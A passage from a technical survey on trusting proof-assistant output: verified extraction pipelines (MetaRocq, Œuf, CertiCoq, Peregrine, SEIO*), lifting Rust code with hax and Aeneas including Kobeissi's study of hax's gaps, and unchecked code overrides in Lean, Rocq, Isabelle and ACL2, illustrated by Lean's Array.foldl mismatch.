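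Verified extraction is available as a plugin, listed at version 1.0.0 in Rocq's package index (Rocq 2026). The plugin handles all of Rocq's constructs, but MetaRocq's developers have not yet verified its translation of cofixpoints, which define potentially infinite data. In the benchmarks Arends reproduces, the new pipeline is about as fast as the old one.

Users still have to trust several things. Dima describes Malfunction's compiler, which includes most of OCaml's back end, as the only step in the pipeline that requires trust. Andrici and colleagues point to another, quotation, in which an OCaml plugin turns a program into a syntax tree so that Rocq can reason about the program's text. If the plugin built the wrong tree, the pipeline would correctly compile the wrong program. Work on verifying quotation for Rocq had made little progress in the three years before February 2026.

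The pipeline is itself a Rocq program, so its developers used the old extractor to produce the first executable version, then used that version to compile the pipeline again. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (Annenkov, Milo and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with a pipeline that builds on MetaCoq's erasure to generate code for Elm, Rust and two smart-contract languages. For large programs, this pipeline can be too slow inside Rocq. Users can extract it to OCaml and run it there, but they then have to trust the ordinary extractor too.

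### Œuf and CertiCoq

Two other projects avoid OCaml as a target and connect Rocq programs to CompCert. They make different compromises.

Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Œuf*, concentrated on quotation. An unverified plugin turns a function such as `max` into a syntax tree called `max_ast`. A function named `denote`, written in Rocq, turns the tree back into a Rocq function, and Rocq's kernel then checks a proof of

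denote max_ast = max.

If the plugin makes a mistake that changes the function, this proof fails. Œuf then compiles the tree to one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CompCert produces x86 assembly.

Œuf's prototype supports only a small source language. It excludes dependent types and user-defined types, and it accepts recursion only through a fixed set of recursion schemes. Users have to rewrite their functions in this style, though they can prove in Rocq that the rewritten function equals the original.

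Œuf also defines which arrangements of memory represent which Rocq values, and a theorem guarantees that the compiled version of a function f, given a representation of x, returns a representation of f(x). A programmer who calls the function from C can use this theorem to prove the whole program correct. Mullen and colleagues tried the compiler on Appel's Rocq specification of the hash function SHA-256 and wrote a C program around it that computes the hash of a file. However, they built the Œuf compiler itself with Rocq's ordinary extractor, because it includes CompCert, which uses handwritten OCaml.

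CertiCoq, now called CertiRocq, accepts much more of Rocq's language because it starts from the output of MetaCoq's erasure. It produces Clight, a subset of C that CompCert or any other C compiler can compile. Using CompCert allows the proofs to extend to assembly. Andrici and colleagues describe CertiCoq as partially verified and note that it relies on unverified quotation.

| | Source programs | Target | Main parts left to trust |
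|---|---|---|---|
| Œuf | No dependent or user-defined types; fixed recursion schemes | x86 assembly, through CompCert | The ordinary extraction that built the compiler; a small runtime |
| CertiCoq | Most Rocq programs, including those with dependent types | C, then assembly through CompCert or another compiler | Quotation; unverified parts of the compiler |
| Verified extraction to OCaml | Most Rocq programs, with guarantees for first-order data | Malfunction, then OCaml's back end | Quotation; OCaml's back end and runtime |

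All three also depend on Rocq's kernel. When Œuf and CertiCoq use CompCert, they inherit the assumptions in its processor descriptions and the gaps after its last verified stage.

### Extending the method to other provers

Once extraction has erased a program's types and proofs, it matters much less which proof assistant the program came from. λ□ is therefore a convenient common target, and several groups have begun to translate other languages into it.

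Dima built a translation from Lean to λ□ so that Lean programs could use Rocq's pipeline. The two languages are similar, but the translation has to handle Lean's `cond` function specially. This function takes a condition and two alternatives as arguments. If a compiler treats it as an ordinary function, the program evaluates both alternatives before choosing one, and a recursive program may never stop. Lean's compiler avoids this by expanding `cond` in place, and Dima's translation does the same. On a small set of benchmarks, the resulting programs ran about 2.5 times slower than those from Lean's own compiler. The translation doesn't support input and output or fixed-width integers, and it has no correctness proof.

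*Peregrine* (2026) extends this approach into a shared tool with front ends for Rocq, Lean and Agda (another proof assistant with dependent types). It can produce OCaml, C, WebAssembly, Rust, Elm and CakeML. Its developers have used it to generate programs from an Agda specification of a blockchain consensus protocol. The Peregrine Project has verified the tool's intermediate stages and some of its front and back ends. Its long-term aim is to verify every route from a prover to a target language.

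Andrici and colleagues built SEIO\* for F\*, a language that programmers have used to write verified cryptographic code for Firefox and the Linux kernel. F\*'s usual extraction is unverified. SEIO\* replaces ordinary quotation with a step that F\* checks for each program, much as Rocq checks Œuf's trees. A function that they verified once and for all then generates the output in a small functional language.

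They also proved a stronger property than correctness. The generated program, linked with any hostile code, behaves like the original F\* program linked with some corresponding source-level code. This preserves properties that compare several runs, such as the absence of information leaks. Ordinary refinement can destroy such properties. Their example is a verified wrapper around an untrusted AI agent. The wrapper saves the contents of a file, lets the agent edit it, and reports success only if the new contents pass a check.

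The theorem applies to hostile code written in the small target language. An unverified step then translates the output to λ□, and Peregrine and the OCaml compiler produce the executable. SEIO\* supports programs that read and write files, but not general recursive functions or full dependent types. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced about 80 of the more than 900 definitions in the F\* development, most of them lemmas with complete proofs.

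### Is unverified extraction a serious risk?

Some researchers argue that proof assistants should not rely on unverified extraction. Rocq and Isabelle use a kernel to check every proof, but not to check the programs their extractors produce. Œuf and CakeML show that provers can generate machine code while requiring users to trust much less, at least for some programs. Forster and colleagues add that extraction involves intricate transformations, and that its implementation has changed since Letouzey described the theory in 2004.

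Monniaux and Boulmé are less worried. They found no CompCert bug that came from extraction, and the extractor bugs they know of from Rocq's bug tracker make OCaml reject the output, so a programmer would notice them immediately. Because extraction mostly follows the structure of the source program, they think an error is unlikely to survive compilation and testing and then occasionally produce a wrong result.

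They also doubt that generating machine code directly is always safer. It removes the OCaml compiler from the trusted computing base, but the new compiler needs accurate descriptions of processor instructions, calling conventions and the interface to other languages. CompCert's bugs show how easy it is to get these wrong. OCaml's compiler has many more users than a compiler written for a few verified projects, so its users are more likely to have found its bugs.

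For a program like CompCert, this is a good argument for spending effort elsewhere first, but it is weaker for a library that other programs call. CompCert's developers control the OCaml on both sides of the boundary, so its record is little evidence of what happens when callers are careless. The failures in `room` and `run` would occur even with a perfect extractor. Verified extraction helps with `run` because its theorem identifies a class of interfaces that are safe to export, but somebody still has to check the bound in `room`.

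Some developers accept unverified extraction because they need a language or device that the verified tools don't serve well. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes a method that extracts verified Rocq code to C++, assumes that the extractor preserves the code's behaviour, and tests the finished program. Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, wanted to run Rocq programs on microcontrollers with 50 KiB of memory. In their tests, the code CertiRocq generated ran out of memory on the larger inputs. They extracted their programs to Scheme and wrote a small virtual machine to run them. This approach stayed within the memory limit but executed up to ten times as many instructions.

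One of their programs signs transactions on a hardware wallet, a device that stores cryptographic keys. They proved in Rocq that its parser neither drops nor reorders any bytes of a transaction. No proof yet connects the bytecode on the device to that parser. Users of the wallet have to trust the extractor, the Scheme compiler, the virtual machine, the Rust compiler, and the code that receives the transaction and displays it for approval.

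## Lifting: translating existing code into a proof assistant

Extraction only helps if the program was written in a proof assistant. Most programs are written in other languages, and few teams would rewrite them for the sake of a proof. Lifting translates such a program into a proof assistant, where people can prove theorems about the translation while the original remains the code that runs.

Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues, in *hax*, give another reason to translate existing code. Verification researchers wrote the most successful verified cryptographic libraries in special languages and compiled them to C or assembly. Developers can use these libraries without seeing the proofs, but the libraries often took teams of experts years to produce, and the developers' own code stays unverified. Hax takes programs written in Rust, a language for low-level software, and lets programmers put specifications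 in the same source files. Rust's compiler already rules out most memory errors, which take up much of the effort of verifying C.

Lifting requires more trust in the translator than extraction does. An extractor's mistake produces a faulty program, which ordinary tests may expose, whereas a lifting tool's mistake produces a faulty model. The deployed program is still the one its developers wrote, so testing it does not check the model. The program may therefore lack the proved property even if the proof is valid and every test passes.

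### From Rust to F\* with hax

Hax works in three stages:

1. The frontend plugs into the Rust compiler and exports the program as a syntax tree, just after type checking. Rust's developers call this form of the program THIR.
2. The engine rewrites the tree in a series of phases, each of which removes a feature that the target language lacks. The route to F\* has 35 phases.
3. The backend prints the result as F\* code.

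The second stage turns a program that changes its variables into one that only defines new values. An assignment such as `t += 5` becomes the definition of a new `t`, which hides the old one. A function that modifies its argument becomes one that returns the modified value, and a loop becomes a function that passes an updated state from one iteration to the next.

In Rust, the midpoint function for 64-bit integers is:

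```
fn mid(l: u64, h: u64) -> u64 { (l + h) / 2 }
```

Without its type annotations, the F\* version amounts to:

```
let mid l h = (l +! h) /! 2
```

The operator `+!` has the precondition that the exact sum fits in the integer type. F\* therefore rejects `mid` until the user adds the requirement l + h < 2⁶⁴, the premise missing from the Lean theorem about natural numbers. F\* proves such conditions using Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas.

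The program also needs a model of every library function it calls. Rust's core library alone has about 2,300 public functions, so hax's developers model the common ones and add others over time. They write the most basic models by hand for each prover. For the rest, they prefer to write a simplified version in Rust and translate it with hax.

Bhargavan and colleagues do not prove that hax's translation preserves a program's meaning, which would require a formal semantics for Rust and for each of hax's target languages. Instead, they translate a program's tests along with the program, run them in F\* or Rocq, and check that the results match. They also generate hundreds of random tests for each function in their model of the standard library.

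### Aeneas and the lower-level route

Aeneas, another tool for lifting Rust, starts from MIR, a form the Rust compiler produces after THIR. MIR makes explicit many details that the source leaves implicit, such as when a program cleans up a value it no longer needs. A companion tool, Charon, exports MIR, and Aeneas translates it into pure functions in Lean or another prover. In Lean, a function's result can be `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would panic (stop with an error), or `div` if it would run forever.

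In *What is the connection between Aeneas and Hax?*, Butterley (2025) asked the Lean community how the two tools differ, and developers of both replied. Son Ho, an Aeneas developer, pointed to functions that return mutable references, which let the caller change part of an existing value. Aeneas handles these in general, while hax, as far as he knew, supported only particular patterns. His team had also proved that the core of Aeneas's translation correctly enforces Rust's rules about references. They planned to extend this to a theorem about the generated code but had not yet done so.

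Some code can't be translated with either tool. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied both to libraries for zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party check another's computation without repeating it. Aeneas couldn't translate a production function named `fold_matrix` because the function works for many number types. The researchers wrote a simpler version for 64-bit integers, `fold_step`, and translated that. They proved that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows if the modulus p satisfies p² ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 1 and all inputs are below p. They also proved that its result matches a formal definition of the algorithm.

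Klaus and colleagues describe `fold_step` as equivalent to the production code. Their pipeline can't prove this because it can't translate the original, so a person manually did the step that lifting is meant to automate.

### Kobeissi's study of hax

In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi looked for Rust programs about which hax gives false or empty assurance. He was not neutral, since his company, Symbolic Software, was already in a public dispute with Cryspen, hax's main developer, over Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). But he published his examples with the F\* code hax produced from them, so others can check them.

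He groups the gaps into three classes:

- **Translation infidelity.** Hax changes something about the program that matters for security.
- **Unverifiable trust boundaries.** F\* has the type of an operation but no statement of what it computes.
- **Specification gaming.** An annotation adds unproved facts to the proof.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, an article about the study, lists four conditions for including an example. The Rust code must compile, and hax must translate it without errors or warnings. The F\* model must differ from the Rust code in a way that compromises a security property, and functional tests must not reveal the difference.

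Gaps can also be classified by how the model differs from the program. In a "facade gap", the model diverges from the program. In a "conditional gap", it diverges only in some builds. In a "scope gap", the model is faithful but lacks something the desired proof needs. The five examples come from two recent standards, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and from the older signature scheme Ed25519 and the cipher ChaCha20.

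| Example | What the Rust code does | What F\* has to work with | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | Retries until the signature meets a bound that protects the secret key | A loop whose termination measure is always 0 | Facade |
| ML-KEM reduction | Wraps on overflow in release builds | Arithmetic that must not overflow | Conditional |
| Ed25519 key preparation | Sets a bit that it should clear | An assumption that the bit is clear | Facade |
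| ML-KEM sampling | Keeps only numbers below 3329, and returns early if it runs out of random bytes | A loop function with no definition | Facade |
| ChaCha20 | Rotates words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits | A rotation function with only a type | Scope |

Kobeissi put a bug in the Rust code only in the Ed25519 example. The other examples show hypothetical bugs that F\* would miss. For instance, a version of ChaCha20 that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would pass the same F\* checks, although the cipher's standard test vectors would expose the error.

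The two loop examples are weaker than the label "facade gap" suggests. To prove that a loop ends, F\* needs a measure, a number that decreases with every iteration. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax uses the constant 0, and F\* has to prove 0 < 0. In Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025), a tutorial that predates the study, F\* reports an error on such a loop, and the tutorial then adds a measure. F\* also rejected both of Kobeissi's loop examples in full verification mode and accepted the other three, though he attributes the rejections to an unrelated limitation of the solver.

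Such a loop would give a developer false assurance only if they told F\* to accept the module without checking it. According to Symbolic Software, projects that use hax do this in practice. This is a serious problem, but it differs from the other examples, in which F\* checked the proofs and accepted them. Even with a better measure, F\* could not work out what the sampling example computes, because the loop's early return makes hax use a loop function that the F\* library declares but does not define.

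### Overflow in debug and release builds

Programmers usually test Rust code in debug builds and ship release builds. By default, a debug build panics when an addition or multiplication overflows, while a release build wraps the result. The strict operators in hax's F\* code match the debug build's behavior.

Kobeissi's example is Barrett reduction, which ML-KEM uses to bring numbers into a small range without changing their remainder modulo 3329. Ordinary division can take a different amount of time for different inputs and so leak secrets. Barrett reduction uses multiplication and a shift instead. In the version that Bhargavan and colleagues verify, x is a signed 32-bit integer, and the function computes

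q = ⌊(20159x + 2²⁵) / 2²⁶⌋

r = x − 3329q.

Since 20159 is close to 2²⁶/3329, q is close to x/3329. Under the precondition −2²⁶ ≤ x ≤ 2²⁶, the proof shows that r has the same remainder as x modulo 3329 and lies strictly between −3329 and 3329.

Suppose a caller violates the precondition by passing x = 2,147,468,668, the smallest positive input for which 3329q doesn't fit in 32 bits. A debug build panics, but a release build wraps in both the multiplication and the subtraction and returns −15,968. This number has the right remainder but is far outside the promised range, so later calculations that rely on the range may also overflow.

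The theorem about Barrett reduction remains true because it covers only inputs that meet the precondition. F\* checks the precondition wherever verified code calls the function. If all the callers have complete proofs, nothing overflows and the two builds agree. Unverified callers can violate the precondition, and Kobeissi reports that some callers skip the necessary reductions.

This danger would remain even if the model's arithmetic matched the build mode. For example, x = 2³⁰ also violates the precondition but causes no overflow, so both builds return −7,152 without a panic. Either way, somebody has to check what the unverified callers pass in.

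Cryspen had described the difference between the builds two years earlier in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024). Because an overflow panics in debug mode and may give an unexpected result in release mode, Cryspen requires a proof that code never panics before proving anything else about it. Kobeissi suggests adding an option to model release builds with wrapping arithmetic. This would make the model more accurate for callers that break the rules, but F\* would no longer require a proof at every addition that the sum fits. An accidental overflow would then be caught only if it violated some other part of the specification. Developers can also switch on Rust's overflow checks in release builds, which makes the code somewhat slower.

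### An assumption that becomes an axiom

Hax's `assume!` macro lets the programmer have F\* accept a fact without proof. `assume!(P)` becomes an axiom in F\* for the rest of the function, but in the Rust program it compiles to an empty value and does nothing.

Ed25519 requires a program to "clamp" a secret number before using it, which means fixing certain bits. The highest bit of the last byte must be 0. Kobeissi's example contains, in essence, these two lines:

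```
s[31] = s[31] | 0x80;           // sets the highest bit
assume!((s[31] & 0x80) == 0);   // asserts that it is 0
```

F\* can derive from the first line that the bit is 1, but the second line adds an axiom that the bit is 0. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so F\* will accept every postcondition, including that the function clamps correctly. F\* reported all the verification conditions as discharged. An ordinary `assert!` in place of `assume!` would have made the program panic on its first run.

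The resulting signatures are still valid for the wrong key, so a test that signs a message and then verifies the signature will pass. Symbolic Software maintains that only a test of the clamped number itself would catch the bug. But the wrong number produces a different public key, so a comparison with the key pairs published in the Ed25519 standard would catch it too. The example therefore doesn't seem to meet the study's fourth condition, although the same trick would work in code without published test data.

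Kobeissi proposes that hax use Z3 to check whether each assumption is consistent with what F\* already has. This would catch the contradiction here, but not a false assumption about something like the result of an external function, because F\* has nothing to compare it with. Reviewers still need to search the source for `assume!` and justify each use.

### What hax's developers claim and what they have changed

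Cryspen treats hax as fallible. In February 2026, two months before the study, Bhargavan listed the hax toolchain among the things his team must review and test, along with the Rust compiler, F\*, the system libraries and all unverified code. The study shows what can go wrong in the hax toolchain.

Kobeissi also describes a large class of programs that hax handles soundly. These programs have loops over fixed ranges, arithmetic with explicit bounds, and arrays with indices known in advance, and F\* requires real proofs that nothing in them overflows. He confirmed by experiment that F\* rejects a function whose body violates its postcondition. Klaus and colleagues, who cite his analysis, used hax only on pure functions with bounded loops.

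Kobeissi considers some of the gaps easy to close. The default loop measure needs a one-line change, and he notified hax's maintainers before publishing. The F\* library declares 113 operations without definitions, about 19% of its model of integers, and he thinks the developers could define many of them. Two others, which have no example in the study, are harder to close. Hax's translation erases references, and it doesn't model the code that Rust runs automatically when a program has finished with a value, for instance to wipe a key from memory. He argues that hax would have to start from MIR, as Aeneas does, to fix these.

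Cryspen has since moved partly in that direction. According to Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026), its developers spent part of April merging Aeneas into hax. In May, Cryspen merged a concrete definition of left rotation into the F\* library, which addresses the gap in the ChaCha20 example. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) then introduced a Lean backend that uses Charon and Aeneas. These announcements don't mention the study, so it may not have prompted the changes.

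The F\* backend still uses the old engine, so existing F\* proofs don't benefit from the new route unless someone redoes them in Lean. The Lean backend also models overflow as a failure, so the difference between debug and release builds remains.

### A deliberately simplified model of GHC

The developers of hax try to translate Rust faithfully. Spector-Zabusky, Li and colleagues (2019), working on the Haskell compiler GHC, chose to change the program during translation because it had more than 182,000 lines of code and they had no hope of verifying all of it. *Embracing a mechanized formalization gap* describes how they translated about 12% of GHC into Rocq with a tool called hs-to-coq, using written instructions called "edits" to tell the tool what to omit, replace or turn into an axiom.

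For example, GHC identifies variables by machine integers, and one edit replaced these with Rocq's unbounded natural numbers so that nobody had to reason about overflow. Other edits removed profiling information and replaced the representation of Haskell types with only an axiom that such a representation exists. If the code under study depends on something an edit removed, Rocq usually rejects the translation.

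Axioms were as dangerous here as `assume!` is in hax. Haskell has a value, `undefined`, that belongs to every type, and an axiom for it would make every theorem provable. GHC's function for reporting internal errors has a similar type. The group made it an axiom only for types that have at least one value, which avoids the contradiction. They justified their other axioms in an appendix.

They then studied two operations on programs in GHC's intermediate language. One substitutes expressions for variables. The other, called exitification, moves an expression out of a loop into a separate function so that GHC can optimize it later. They wanted to prove that both operations keep every variable within the scope of its definition.

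The proof for exitification failed because GHC had a bug. Suppose a loop has two parameters, both named `x`, the first a Boolean and the second an integer. Inside the loop, `x` means the integer. When exitification moved an expression out of such a loop, it created a function with both parameters and called it with `x` twice, passing an integer where the function expected a Boolean. GHC doesn't normally produce such loops at this stage, but plugins can. The group fixed the bug in GHC and verified the corrected version. They also found that a comment in GHC misstated the requirements for substitution, and GHC's developers rewrote it.

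A simplified model is better at finding bugs than at ruling them out. Once the failed proof had pointed to a suspicious case, people could check it against the real compiler, so the simplifications no longer mattered. The completed proofs, however, hold only for the edited model. They don't cover integer overflow, and the group couldn't state two of GHC's documented rules for these loops because the edits had removed the information the rules refer to.

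Spector-Zabusky and colleagues accept this because the alternative was a handwritten model, which they think would have been less faithful and harder to compare with GHC. The edit files record each simplification, so a reader can see that variable identifiers became unbounded numbers and decide whether that matters. The F\* code from hax does not record the difference between debug and release builds, so users have to learn about it from the documentation.

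## Overrides: running something other than the verified definition

The edits to GHC simplified the model and left the running code unchanged. An override instead keeps the simple definition in the proof assistant for proofs and has the code generator put something faster in the running program.

Programmers want this because the definitions that are easiest to reason about are often very slow. Proof assistants usually define natural numbers in unary form, as chains of successors. If S n is the successor of n, two equations define addition:

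m + 0 = m

m + S n = S (m + n)

A proof by induction can follow these two cases directly, but a program that does so takes one step for every successor in its second argument. The midpoint example added 2⁶³ and 2⁶³ + 2. In unary, this would take more than 9 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 292 years at a billion steps per second. In binary, it takes 64 steps, one per digit. The unary program would also run out of memory before it finished, since a 64-bit OCaml program that stores each successor as a separate 16-byte object needs 16 GB for the number one billion.

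In *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?*, Jam (2021) noticed that Lean's `Nat.add` has a body that is convenient for proofs but runs as a fast external routine. He wanted to do the same for his own functions.

### Lean's three annotations

Gabriel Ebner answered Jam with a tiny example, which looks like this in Lean's current spelling:

```
def three := 3

@[implemented_by three]
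def fortyTwo := 42
```

The `implemented_by` annotation makes the compiler send every call to a replacement for the original definition, without requiring a proof that the two agree. For example, the annotated `fortyTwo` equals 42 in a proof but evaluates to 3 in a compiled program.

Lean's documentation has a more useful example, a function that tests whether two arrays of natural numbers are equal. Its replacement first checks whether both arrays are the same object in memory and, if they are, returns true without looking at the elements. This shortcut is correct because every natural number equals itself. It would be wrong for floating-point numbers, which include a value called NaN ("not a number") that doesn't equal itself. The shortcut would return true when comparing an array containing NaN with itself, where the correct answer is false, and Lean would accept this version too.

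The `extern` annotation, which brings in outside code, requires no proof either. For example, `Array.usize` returns an array's size as a `USize`, an unsigned integer of the machine's word size. Its logical definition computes the size as a natural number and converts it, while the compiled code reads the size from the runtime's record of the array. According to Lean's *Init.Data.Array.Basic*, the result is always exact, although "this is not provable".

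The third annotation, `csimp`, does require a proof. To replace a function f, the programmer writes a second function g, proves that f = g, and attaches `csimp` to the theorem. The compiler then uses g wherever the program calls f. Lean's library does this for `List.foldr`, which combines the elements of a list from the right. Proofs use a short recursive definition, while compiled programs use a version that works through an array.

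A `csimp` theorem affects only code that Lean compiles after it, so older code may still call the slow function. Lean has an optional check that helps developers find such calls. Missing one only makes the program slower, since the two functions return the same results.

Even `csimp` doesn't remove all need to trust overrides. The theorem about `List.foldr` proves that the function equals its faster version, but it covers only the logical definitions of the array operations that version uses, and some of those operations have unproved replacements of their own. Meiburg (2025) argued that `csimp` usually gives mathematicians the speed they need, so proofs by computation could have an option to refuse the other two annotations.

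### Overrides in Rocq, Isabelle and ACL2

Rocq's command `Extract Constant` takes the name of a constant and a piece of text, and the extractor copies the text into the generated program. According to Rocq's manual, the extractor doesn't check this text, even for syntax errors. The OCaml compiler will catch a syntax error, but it won't detect that a replacement for addition subtracts.

One override can also make others necessary. Users can map Rocq's unary numbers to OCaml's machine integers, but according to the manual, `Nat.mul` still takes quadratic time. The new representation doesn't change the recursive definition, which multiplies by repeated addition and adds by repeatedly taking successors. Multiplying 10,000 by 10,000 therefore takes about 100 million steps. To speed this up, users have to replace the multiplication function too, which gives them another unchecked piece of OCaml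 to trust.

Isabelle's equivalent is `code_printing`. When Genet asked how to make generated code use types already present elsewhere in his project, Andreas Lochbihler recommended the command but warned that, for the correctness of the generated code, using it "is like adding axioms". Users can also remove a replacement. Florian Haftmann showed Johansson how to do this for the function that joins two lists, by repeating the command for Haskell with the replacement left blank. Isabelle users who want speed without this risk can prove a new equation for a function and have the code generator use that instead.

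ACL2, a prover whose programs are also Lisp programs, has a construct named `mbe`, for "must be equal". The programmer supplies two pieces of code, one for the logic and one for execution, and has to prove that they agree. ACL2's *Mbe* gives the factorial function as an example. The logical version is the usual recursive definition, with 0! = 1 and n! = n × (n − 1)!. On large inputs, it can overflow the stack, because each call has to wait for the next one before it can multiply. The executable version carries the product along in a second argument, acc:

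fact1(0, acc) = acc

fact1(n, acc) = fact1(n − 1, n × acc) for n > 0

To justify the replacement, the user first proves that fact1(n, acc) = acc × n!. This follows by induction on n:

1. If n = 0, both sides equal acc.
2. If the equation holds for n − 1, then fact1(n, acc) = fact1(n − 1, n × acc) = n × acc × (n − 1)! = acc × n!.

Setting acc to 1 gives fact1(n, 1) = n!, so ACL2 can run `fact1` whenever a program asks for a factorial.

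The two versions need to agree only on inputs that satisfy the function's guard, a condition that callers must meet. In another example from the documentation, the logical code returns x and the executable code returns y. ACL2 accepts the pair because the guard requires x = y. The proof of equality doesn't guarantee that the executable code terminates, and ACL2 has a separate construct, `defexec`, for proving termination.

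Some extensions of ACL2 need to do things that its logic can't justify, such as running raw Lisp or operating system commands. ACL2's *Defttag* explains how a programmer can enable these features by declaring a trust tag. The documentation calls the tag a contract in which the programmer guarantees that the extension is correct, in whatever sense the programmer defines.

ACL2 doesn't require a proof that the replacement code matches the verified definition, but it uses trust tags to track who promised that it does. When ACL2 certifies a file of definitions and theorems, it records every trust tag in that file and in all the files it includes. Certification fails if a file contains a tag that the user hasn't explicitly allowed. ACL2 also prints a one-line note for each tag, so someone who recertifies everything from scratch can search the output for these notes and inspect the code behind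 each promise.

| Mechanism | What can run instead of the definition | Required proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's `implemented_by` | Another Lean function, including an unsafe one | None |
| Lean's `extern` | Outside code, usually in C | None |
| Lean's `csimp` | Another Lean function, but not an unsafe one | The two functions are equal |
| Rocq's `Extract Constant` | Any text in the target language | None |
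| Isabelle's `code_printing` | Any text in the target language | None |
| ACL2's `mbe` | Other ACL2 code | The two versions agree on all inputs that satisfy the guard |
| ACL2's trust tags | Raw Lisp and system commands, among other things | None, but ACL2 records the tag |

### An array that summed to both 6 and 0

In December 2025, a Lean user named cmlsharp found a mismatch in Lean's standard library. `Array.foldl` combines the elements of an array from left to right, starting with an initial value. With addition and the initial value 0, it turns [1, 2, 3] into 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Callers can also give a start index and a stop index to fold only part of the array.

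cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, summed [1, 2, 3] with a stop index of 5, although the array has only three elements. By the logical definition, the result was 6. In compiled code, it was 0.

`Array.foldl` relies on a more general function, `foldlM`, and an `implemented_by` annotation replaces `foldlM` with `foldlMUnsafe`. In simplified form, the definition that proofs use makes this choice:

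```
if stop ≤ size then fold from start to stop
else fold from start to size
```

The replacement made this one:

```
if stop ≤ size then fold from start to stop
else return the initial value
```

The size is 3 and the stop index is 5, so both versions take the `else` branch. The definition lowers the stop index to 3 and adds all the elements. The replacement returned 0 without adding anything.

Most programs never reach this branch because the stop index defaults to the size of the array. But cmlsharp could prove a contradiction from the two answers, using a Lean tactic that accepts the output of compiled code as evidence.

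The next question was which answer was right. In a quick survey, cmlsharp found that most languages either report an error when a range runs past the end of an array, as Rust and Go do, or shorten the range, as Python and JavaScript do. None treated the range as empty. Lean's `foldr`, which works from the right, seemed to shorten the range in both its versions. Bhavik Mehta pointed out that the library also had a theorem specifying how `foldlM` should treat a stop index other than the default.

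Henrik Böving posted a fix within an hour of the report. The next morning, another user, GasStationManager, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found a bug in the fixed version. If the start index was at or beyond the end of the array and the stop index was even larger, the program crashed with a memory error.

cmlsharp had understood the fix to mean that both versions would now return the initial value. The crash points the other way. Code that returned the initial value for every oversized stop index would have had no reason to read the array in that case. The release notes for Lean 4.28.0, from Lean (2026), also locate the bug in the "optimized and unsafe implementation" and list a second change that corrects an oversight in the first. It therefore seems that the developers made the fast code match the definition, so that the sum is 6 in both.

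Using the mismatch to prove a false theorem required the tactic that cmlsharp used, and the release notes describe the mismatch as exploitable only that way. But an ordinary program could also get the wrong sum. Someone could have proved that their program returned 6, compiled it, and received 0.

cmlsharp also asked why `foldl` takes indices at all. If programmers first selected part of an array and then folded that part, only the selection code would have to deal with bad indices. Böving replied that selecting part of an array currently allocates memory for a small structure, unless the compiler can optimize it away, though he suspected that the original reason was simply that the indices were possible to add.

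### Proving that the two versions agree

Let f be the definition that proofs use and f′ the code that runs. The override is safe if

∀x. f(x) = f′(x).

Here x stands for all the arguments together. For `foldl`, these are the combining function, the initial value, the array and the two indices. The arguments for summing [1, 2, 3] up to index 5 are one value of x for which the equation failed.

Trying to prove this equation would have exposed the bug, but Lean often can't express it. If f′ is a C function, Lean has its name and type but no description of what it computes. Somebody would have to write a model of the C function, or lift the function into Lean, and then trust that the model matches the C.

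If f′ is an `unsafe` Lean function, Lean does have its source code, but theorems can't mention it, because unsafe functions may break rules that the logic needs to stay consistent. One example is `modifyM`, which changes one element of an array and appears in *Init.Data.Array.Basic*, part of LeanSearch's searchable copy of Lean's library source. Lean can update an object in place only if nothing else in the program refers to it, so the unsafe version temporarily replaces the element with a dummy value. In an array of strings, the dummy isn't a string. According to a comment in the code, this works because the runtime stores all arrays the same way, whatever their element type. In Lean's logic, an array of strings can contain only strings, so the intermediate array doesn't exist there.

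Another obstacle is that equality may depend on the limits of the machine. Fast array code counts positions with `USize` integers instead of natural numbers. On a 64-bit machine, a `USize` can be at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the fast code is right only for arrays with fewer than 2⁶⁴ elements. The runtime can't create a larger array, but Lean's logic has no such limit. As Lean's manual explains, an array in proofs is a wrapper around a list, and a list can have any finite length.

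cmlsharp called the limit unprovable. In fact, Lean can disprove it. The expression `Array.replicate (2^64) ()` defines an array of 2⁶⁴ copies of a trivial value, and it is a perfectly good array in the logic, even though no computer could build it. Adding the size limit to Lean as an axiom would therefore make every statement provable.

A theorem can instead take the limit as a premise:

∀x. size(x) < 2⁶⁴ → f(x) = f′(x),

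where size(x) is the size of the array in x. This resembles the condition l + h < 2⁶⁴ in the midpoint example, except that callers don't have to check it, because the runtime enforces it for every array that a program can create. cmlsharp suggested adding theorems of this kind to Lean's library. One about `foldl` would have been impossible to prove while the bug was there, since an array of three elements satisfies the premise and the theorem would have implied that 6 = 0.

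To state such a theorem, the developers would first have to rewrite the fast version as safe Lean code. This would probably also have prevented the crash, because Lean's fast function for reading an array element takes a proof that the index is within the array, and safe code has to supply a real one. Even with the theorem, they would have to connect the two versions with `implemented_by`, because `csimp` accepts only an equation without premises. cmlsharp (2025), in *(nevermind)*, complained about having to write nearly the same function twice, but found in benchmarks that the `USize` version was significantly faster.

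In *Lean's TCB for executable programs*, Rute (2023) thought overrides were probably one of the largest things users of compiled Lean programs had to trust. Mario Carneiro replied that they were at least easy to list. He expected developers could prove some of them correct outright and others only as refinements, while the rest would require reasoning about Lean's runtime. Where developers have no proof, they can still run both versions on the same inputs. Lean's developers did this in 2026 for floating-point numbers, which previously had no logical definition. According to the notes for version 4.33.0 in Lean's manual, they added a logical model and used test cases to compare it with the native implementation.

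## Proofs that rely on running code

The mismatch in `Array.foldl` could prove a false theorem because Lean lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code.

### How a computation becomes an axiom

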